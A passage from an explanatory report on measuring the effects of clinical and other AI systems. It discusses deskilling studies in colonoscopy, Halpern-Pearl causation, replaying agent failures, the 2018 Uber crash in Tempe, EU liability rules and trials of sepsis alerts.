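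The double wedge also assumes that staff don't influence one another. If doctors warn their colleagues about the AI's mistakes, or compete for the same intensive care beds, the trial may have to randomise whole sites. And it assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation, which rules out a chatbot that adapts to its user.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, all of which appeared in 2023 or later, and only 51 dealt with these changes. Only 68 of the 274 took place in real working conditions, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which is hardly enough to form a habit. The count of 51 is approximate, because an AI research tool first classified the trials and Wang, checking alone, changed the classification on this point for 36 of them.

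### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, which was about colonoscopy. A standard measure of skill at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months or so before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to allow for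 the time doctors needed to get used to the AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years in practice.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. In the later period alone, the AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Detection with the AI on was 3.1 points lower than detection before the AI was introduced, though after adjustment this difference was not statistically significant either.

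Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, by 8.1 points on average in one meta-analysis of 20 trials. Budzyń and colleagues infer that if using the AI weakened the doctors' unassisted work in those trials, part of that gain came from lower detection in the comparison group. Even a 6-point decline in every trial would leave a gain of about 2 points.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because it included no doctors who worked in early 2022 without ever having used the AI. Such a group would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons, and several are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre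 España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study included only diagnostic colonoscopies, so doctors who had stopped doing screening examinations may have been only a little busier than before.

The suspension may also have changed which patients came. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust for much else because the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases.

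Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. That might explain why those centres dropped further than the others, but it explains the overall drop only if the doctors' overall detection rate had been unusually high that autumn. The result also depends heavily on the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

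Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully when the AI is off. That could still harm patients, but it might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill. It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed, because the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

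### Later studies of colonoscopy

No one has replicated the Polish result, and a Norwegian trial did not find a similar decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after they lost it. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

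| | Before | With AI | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between these doctors' patients, the analysis found no significant change in either group from before they had the AI to after.

This doesn't refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. The inexperienced doctors' third phase came on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is withdrawn, in which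 case both results could be right.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates even improved. But they might have improved with three years of practice anyway, and the study had no comparison group without the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team acknowledges that it is hard to separate the AI's direct effect from skills the doctors picked up by using it, because they worked both with and without it throughout. Trials that randomise case by case have the same difficulty.

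The reply is to a letter by Henry and East, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), about a different possible harm. The Japanese doctors found invasive cancer about twice as often without the AI as with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in ways nobody measured, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and would have been hard to miss. That is plausible, but differences large enough to double the cancer rate could also have distorted the study's other comparisons between the groups.

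Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

### Is a lost skill the model's fault?

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the fall in detection is a governance problem. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

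Some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. In the invented hospital, long-term users make 17 errors with the AI and 24 without it, while doctors who never had it make 20. If the AI is unavailable for 2% of cases, long-term users average 17.1 errors, well below 20. The hospital would have been better off never installing the AI only if it were unavailable for more than 43% of cases.

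But doctors also need their old skill when the AI is on, to notice when it is wrong, and this calculation assumes they don't. Some of the 3 errors that habituation adds may come from doctors who can no longer see what the AI has missed.

To find out how far the loss depends on training, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to have the AI or not, and to attend monthly practice sessions without it or not. After a year, it would test everyone with the AI off:

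| Errors per 100 cases, AI off | No practice sessions | Monthly practice sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 20 | 19 |
| Long use of the AI | 24 | 20 |

The skilling effect is +4 without the sessions and +1 with them. The other 3 errors occur only when doctors use the AI and don't practise without it, so the hospital can't use the table to divide them between the model and the training policy, just as the 14 lives in the earlier table couldn't be divided between the model and the response team. The table does show that the sessions prevent 4 errors per 100 unassisted cases among doctors who use the AI. If long-term users had made 24 errors even with the sessions, the hospital would need a different remedy from this kind of practice. If doctors who had never used the AI had also gone from 20 to 24 errors during the year, the hospital should look for another cause, such as workload.

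A hospital choosing between two models should still ask whether staff lose skills faster with one than with the other under the same training policy. That would be a difference between the models, even if better training could reduce the loss with both.

Evaluators can treat a manager's cut in checking time the same way. If every doctor in a trial has ten minutes per case, the trial measures the AI's effect given ten minutes. A hospital that cuts the time to two minutes because it has the AI will get a different effect. To predict that effect, the trial needs to compare doctors who have the AI and two minutes with doctors who have ten minutes and no AI.

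## Finding the causes of a single harmful event

All the designs so far estimate averages over patients, defendants or doctors. These averages are little help to the family of the woman who died on the invented ward in April, who want to know what caused her death.

The package saved a net eight lives on the ward, but it may also have caused some deaths. Based on the totals alone, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 48. Similarly, police software that makes wrongful arrests less common can still cause one.

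If a system raises deaths from 50 to 60, chance aside, it caused at least 10 of the 60, or one in six. The average alone would make it more likely than not that the system caused a given death only if deaths more than doubled. Details of the events can narrow the range. Suppose the ward's package could harm patients only by drawing the response nurse away, and the records show that she was answering a page when 3 of the 48 got worse. Then the package caused at most 3 of the deaths.

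### The but-for test and where it fails

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works for most events, but Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known case where it fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw was clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

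The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation*, the causation of particular events, to deal with such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, a fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. If we hold some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were, and change the supposed cause, the outcome no longer occurs.
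3. No smaller part of the supposed cause would do.

In the example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

Now take a hospital where the patient in bed 5 is deteriorating, but the alert wrongly sends the only doctor to bed 4. A nurse at a desk should check every alert against the monitors, but she is absent. The patient in bed 5 dies. What caused the death depends on what the nurse would have done:

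| Checking procedure | Wrong alert | Absent nurse |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor leaves at once, and the nurse would have redirected him | Cause | Cause |
| The doctor may leave only after the nurse confirms that the alert is right | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| The doctor leaves at once, and the nurse would have approved the alert without looking | Cause | Not a cause |

Under the first procedure, the patient dies only if both things go wrong, so each passes the but-for test. Under the second, either failure is enough to cause the death. If the alert had been correct, the nurse would still have been away from her desk and unable to confirm it, and if she had been at her desk, she would have refused to confirm the wrong alert. Neither failure passes the but-for test, so the death seems to have no cause. On Halpern's definition, the cause is the two failures together, because the patient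 lives only if we change both, and each failure is part of that cause. Lawyers use the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both failures pass this test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with Halpern's approach.

The third verdict can change if we describe the events in more detail. Suppose we also record whether the alert went out unchecked or with the nurse's approval. In fact she didn't approve it. If we hold that fixed and imagine her at the desk, somebody corrects the alert and the patient lives, so her absence counts as a cause. Halpern finds the same problem with an engineer who switches a train onto another track that leads to the same station. He rules out imagined situations that are less normal than what happened. That would exclude the situation in which a nurse who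 approves everything doesn't approve this alert. But investigators can disagree about what is normal and how much detail to include.

Halpern doesn't claim to have found the one right definition, and doubts that anyone could prove a definition right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but proposes a competing definition and notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. For an investigator, the choice of definition probably matters less than the facts needed to apply it, above all whether the nurse would have caught the error.

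### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace this yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause in question made a difference to the outcome. If someone wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The wrong alert and the absent nurse each have a responsibility of 1 under the first checking procedure and 1/2 under the second. These numbers aren't shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1, as they do under the first procedure, where the sum is 2.

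Blame also depends on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected. If the nurse left her desk believing that the next alert had a 1% chance of being fatally wrong, her blame under the first procedure is 0.01. If the system had been naming the wrong beds all evening and she put the chance at 30%, her blame is 0.3.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply similar ideas to a system that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The AI decides when it is confident and passes the other images to a human. An error is avoidable if the human working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if not. The system made 158 errors:

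| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases |
| Inevitable, AI decided alone | 83 | The same |
| Inevitable, AI asked the human | 2 | The human |

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the AI and its designers responsible for the 83 errors in the middle row because they think an AI should consider asking for help. That is a standard of conduct rather than a finding about causes, since the errors would have happened anyway. The "human" in the experiment was also a second, stronger AI model. The researchers could run it on every image to find out what it would have decided, which nobody can do with a radiologist.

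### Replaying the event

An investigator can still rerun the software. *Counterfactual replay* reconstructs an event from its logs, changes one thing and estimates what would have followed. For the woman in April, it could go like this:

1. Recover the inputs exactly as the system received them, and the versions of the model and threshold then in use. The logs show a score of 58 against a threshold of 60, and a blood test result that reached the system an hour late.
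2. Rerun the model with nothing changed, and check that it gives 58 again.
3. Rerun it with the error corrected. With the blood result on time, the score is 63, and the system would have sent a page at 1.05 a.m. (If the system had sent a wrong page, the investigator would also try removing it.)
4. Estimate what the staff on duty would have done with the page.
5. Estimate whether that would have saved her.

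Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, shows why the second step matters. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a test environment in 24 states, then restored them and continued with a fixed script. The environment's tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well removed every difference. Even without it, the restored copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who only repeated the replay, without comparing it to the original run, would have trusted it.

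How exact a replay must be depends on the question. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in full, and with the random numbers reset before each step, 68 did. Most of the mismatches were in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. The final database and test results matched in 66 and 70 runs, respectively. An investigator studying what staff did would need the printed text to match too, because staff read that text.

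The replay also has to start before the error has affected anything else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that changing only what an agent sees, and leaving everything else as it was, misses any harm the error has already done. If a false low score at noon led a nurse to cancel her two o'clock check, a replay that starts at three o'clock with the corrected score still leaves the check cancelled.

If a model gives a different answer each time, the investigator can run the original and corrected versions many times and compare how often harm follows, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does. A correction that prevents the harm doesn't necessarily address its earliest cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well people or programs diagnose agent failures, notes this and gives credit for any effective correction.

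The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody can recreate the nurse's state of mind at 1.05 a.m. Suppose the hospital finds 40 earlier night-time pages sent while the response nurse was busy. Someone reached the bedside within 15 minutes in 24 of those cases, and doctors estimate that treatment at that stage saves one patient in four. A page would then have had about a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.25) of saving the woman. That chance rises to 20% if that night's staff would have answered 80% of pages in time, and falls to 7.5% if they would have answered 30%. Asking the staff is unlikely to settle how they would have responded, since they now know that she died. The hospital could show similar staff the same screens in a simulation without telling them the outcome, but they would know that no patient was at risk.

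A replay is therefore possible only if the hospital has kept the inputs with their arrival times, the software versions and any random settings, as well as the model's score. Replaying the human step also requires a record of what the screen showed, who opened the alert and when, what they did about it, and what else they had to do at the time.

### Safety constraints and the moral crumple zone

Investigators using replay test one change at a time and must choose which changes to test. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a broader approach based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, each level of an organisation, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, should enforce constraints on the level below and receive feedback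 from it. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, even if no component has broken. Investigators using her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), start from the hazard and map who should have controlled it. At each level, they ask which constraint failed and why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

An investigation that stops at the last person involved can miss other causes. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

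*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results on whether people blame humans or AI systems more. In one experiment on autonomous vehicles, participants blamed the humans less than the systems. In another on farming, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

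On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

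| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object, then becomes bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
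| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added a one-second delay to braking so that the car wouldn't brake violently at false alarms. If the software couldn't avoid a crash, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

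Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone.

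The investigation included three counterfactuals similar to those in a replay. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

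If these estimates are right, the disabled braking, the old software and the operator's inattention all pass the but-for test. As with the first checking procedure in the hospital, correcting any one of them would probably have prevented the death, so there is no sensible way to attribute a percentage of it to each. But the estimates aren't equally good. Uber tested its own product, and the new software contained several changes. Nobody simulated a second operator, who might have noticed the woman, told the first operator to put the phone away, or become just as bored.

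Leveson's approach brings in levels that these reruns leave out. Arranged in her way, the NTSB's findings look like this:

| Level | Constraint | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Brake for people in the road | Did not predict the woman's path, and delayed braking |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Watched her phone |
| Uber | Keep operators alert and provide back-ups | Rarely reviewed videos of operators, removed the second one and disabled Volvo's braking |
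| Arizona | Check safety plans before allowing tests | Had no approval process for such tests |
| Federal regulator | Assess developers' safety plans | Left safety reports voluntary |

A CAST analysis also covers why the operator stopped watching. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber could have expected her attention to lapse and could have seen it on its cameras. We can't use CAST to estimate how likely a state approval process would have been to prevent the crash, and almost any missing rule can look like a failed constraint afterwards.

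The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits Elish's description. The operator had no say over the disabled braking or the missing colleague, but Uber had banned phone use and she could have put her phone down.

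### Legal tests in the European Union

Legal decisions rarely require a complete account of an event's causes. The EU's AI Act uses a causal test to determine which events the provider of a high-risk system must report. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" results in a serious outcome, such as a death. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the malfunction must have caused the harm, or be likely to have caused it.

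The word "indirectly" covers a wrong alert that harms a patient through a doctor's decision. It is less clear what a provider should do when either of two failures was enough to cause the harm, as under the hospital's second checking procedure. A provider that applied the but-for test could conclude it had nothing to report, while one that followed Halpern would report its part of the cause. Following Halpern seems better, since the purpose of reporting is to detect risks early. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for these rules. Two months after publishing it, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so providers should check the start date against the Act as amended.

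Compensation is a separate matter. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

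- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

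EU courts could already use some presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling that let national courts infer causation in vaccine cases without a scientific consensus.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a replay might help it do so. If the alert system in April was defective, the manufacturer could try to show that the woman would have died even if staff had been paged. The 15% estimate would support that argument, but the hospital's records of how staff respond would matter as much as the manufacturer's logs. The family could not prove a defect just by showing that a later version would have flagged her, because under the directive the existence of a better product is not enough.

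Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person also stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. If a defective alert sent the doctor to the wrong bed, its maker would owe the family the same amount even if the nurse's absence from her desk contributed to the harm.

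## Medicine

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know its average effect, whereas a legal claim concerns one patient. Sepsis alerts are a useful first example because researchers have evaluated them with both weak and strong study designs. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so a model that detects sepsis before the staff do could save lives.

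### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. A study of five hospitals, published in 2022, reported a relative fall in deaths of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%), or 3.3 percentage points. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), this figure comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

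The 18.7% is at best the effect of confirming a TREWS alert promptly, not of having TREWS, because TREWS had flagged everyone in both groups. Taj and colleagues judge even that estimate to be at serious risk of bias, because the speed of confirmation also depends on staffing, how clear the diagnosis is and how the illness is developing.

Staffing alone could produce a difference of about this size. Suppose that confirming an alert does nothing for patients, and that 12% of 1,000 sepsis patients die on well-staffed shifts and 18% of another 1,000 die on short-staffed ones. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on the well-staffed shifts and 40% on the others. Among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, 168 of 1,200 die (14.0%). Among the rest, 132 of 800 die (16.5%). The death rate is 15% lower with prompt confirmation only because more of those patients were on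 well-staffed shifts.

Obvious illness could bias the result in either direction. A patient with a high fever and an infected wound will get a quick confirmation, and would have got quick antibiotics without any alert. A patient with vague symptoms may wait longer for both. But staff may attend first to the patients who are closest to death, which would make prompt confirmation look harmful. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that one hospital's version of TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ damage, so some of its patients probably looked ill already.

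*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a paper from October 2026, contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure dropped to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A model that learns from doctors' suspicions can score well without giving them new information. At one hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. By contrast, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

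The October paper suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and doctors helped to design it, though it acknowledges that the two systems differ in other ways. Their involvement may well explain why staff responded to TREWS, but it can't explain a fall in deaths, because no one has yet shown that TREWS caused one.

### COMPOSER

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared deaths before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER. In the first five months of use, 9.5% of 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the previous 23 months projected that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points (17% in relative terms), or 22 fewer deaths.

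More than half of this effect comes from the projection. Before COMPOSER, 10.3% of sepsis patients died, so the observed fall was 0.8 points, or about 9 lives. The other 1.1 points depend on the claim that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The projection accounted for the season, patient numbers and other illnesses, and the alert's first five months ran from December to April, when a rise is plausible. But the earlier winters in the data were both during the pandemic and may be a poor guide to the next one. The patients' ages and severity scores were about the same before and after, which gives no obvious reason to expect a higher death rate.

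The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. Researchers usually identify sepsis in hospital records partly from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt such orders, which could add mild cases to the count and so lower the death rate, as in the earlier example of kidney injury. The similar severity scores make this less likely, and winter infections could account for the extra patients.

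COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than emergency doctors do. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month. In about 55% of cases the nurse replied that she would tell the doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner than patients whose nurse closed the alert without replying. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert could plausibly have saved lives this way. But nurses chose which alerts to pass on, and probably chose the clearest cases.

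Other things may have changed too. The hospitals spent about six months preparing for the launch, and the alert may have made staff think about sepsis more often, even when it hadn't fired. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement programmes at the time, but they had no comparison emergency department without COMPOSER. Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate.

Deaths fell significantly at one hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but not at the other, a specialist centre. The same model may have had different effects at the two hospitals, or the effects may have been the same and only one was statistically significant by chance.

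### Extra staff and late responses

The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced an alert for patient deterioration at 19 hospitals, one after another. Its evaluation compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals using the programme with those who crossed it at hospitals still waiting for it. Taj and colleagues report that 30-day mortality was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

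This staged rollout gives a better comparison than either sepsis study. But Kaiser also employed nurses at a remote centre to check the scores and call each hospital's response team, so the 16% reflects the combined effect of the model and these nurses. Hospitals that started early may also have had better computer systems or larger response teams.

Studies of other deterioration alerts have the same problem. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) assessed six publications that reported hospital deaths. None controlled for the training, new care procedures and staff involvement that came with the alert.

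*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a Korean study designed to avoid this problem by adding no staff and leaving procedures unchanged. But the study lost that advantage by comparing patients according to whether staff responded to the alert within 24 hours, a weakness described earlier.

A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could reassess him, may therefore have counted as "usual care". There were about 31 cardiac arrests in that group and 15 in the group that got a response. If 8 of the 31 happened before staff would have responded, moving those patients to the other group would remove the unadjusted difference, leaving arrest rates of 1.5% in one group and 1.6% in the other.

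The time of day could matter as well. The hospital's response team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so an alert on a Sunday night was probably less likely to get a response. The analysis adjusted for the day of admission but not for the hour of the alert. However, patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert fired, which would tend to hide a benefit.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

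Taj and colleagues found two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, both in emergency departments. In an American trial with 598 patients, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The alert came with an automatic message to a pharmacist, who may have contributed much of the benefit. To find out how much the model mattered, the hospital would need a group in which a simple rule on vital signs sent the same message.

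A Thai trial compared a machine-learning alert with a rule-based one. With the model, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under the rule, but the median wait was only four minutes shorter (46 minutes versus 50). The trial assigned whole shifts to one alert or the other, and the groups were unequal in size. It also had only 574 patients, far too few to detect a plausible difference in deaths.

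The falls in mortality reported for TREWS and COMPOSER are close to the average for sepsis alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Even if the whole 17% fall in San Diego were real, a simpler alert might have achieved it.

### One model before and after coaching

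Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. An officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda, which runs the clinics, randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each one access to the AI tool. For the rest, the tool ran in the background without showing them its output. Outside physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group they came from. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

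During the first month, Penda trained the officers but did little else to encourage them to use the AI. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so the officers who could see the warnings often did not act on them. From March, Penda appointed champions in each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

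The reduction in errors, compared with officers who didn't have the tool, also changed:

| Type of error | First month (95% confidence interval) | With coaching (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

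These are relative reductions. In the coaching period, the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects as evidence for the value of active deployment. They may be right, but other things around the model changed too. During the first month, Penda found that the tool responded too slowly to be useful and rewrote the code, which cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also adjusted the prompts and warning thresholds. By March, the officers had also had a month's practice. Chance can't be ruled out either. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one for treatment errors about one time in fourteen.

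The coaching also went only to officers with the AI. The second column therefore compares officers who had the model and coaching with officers who had neither, so it doesn't measure the model's conditional effect given coaching. The study lacks one cell of the four-cell table for the second invented hospital, coaching without the model. Penda could have filled that cell fairly easily by coaching some officers in the comparison group on their mistakes, which the silent tool was already recording, without ever showing them a warning.

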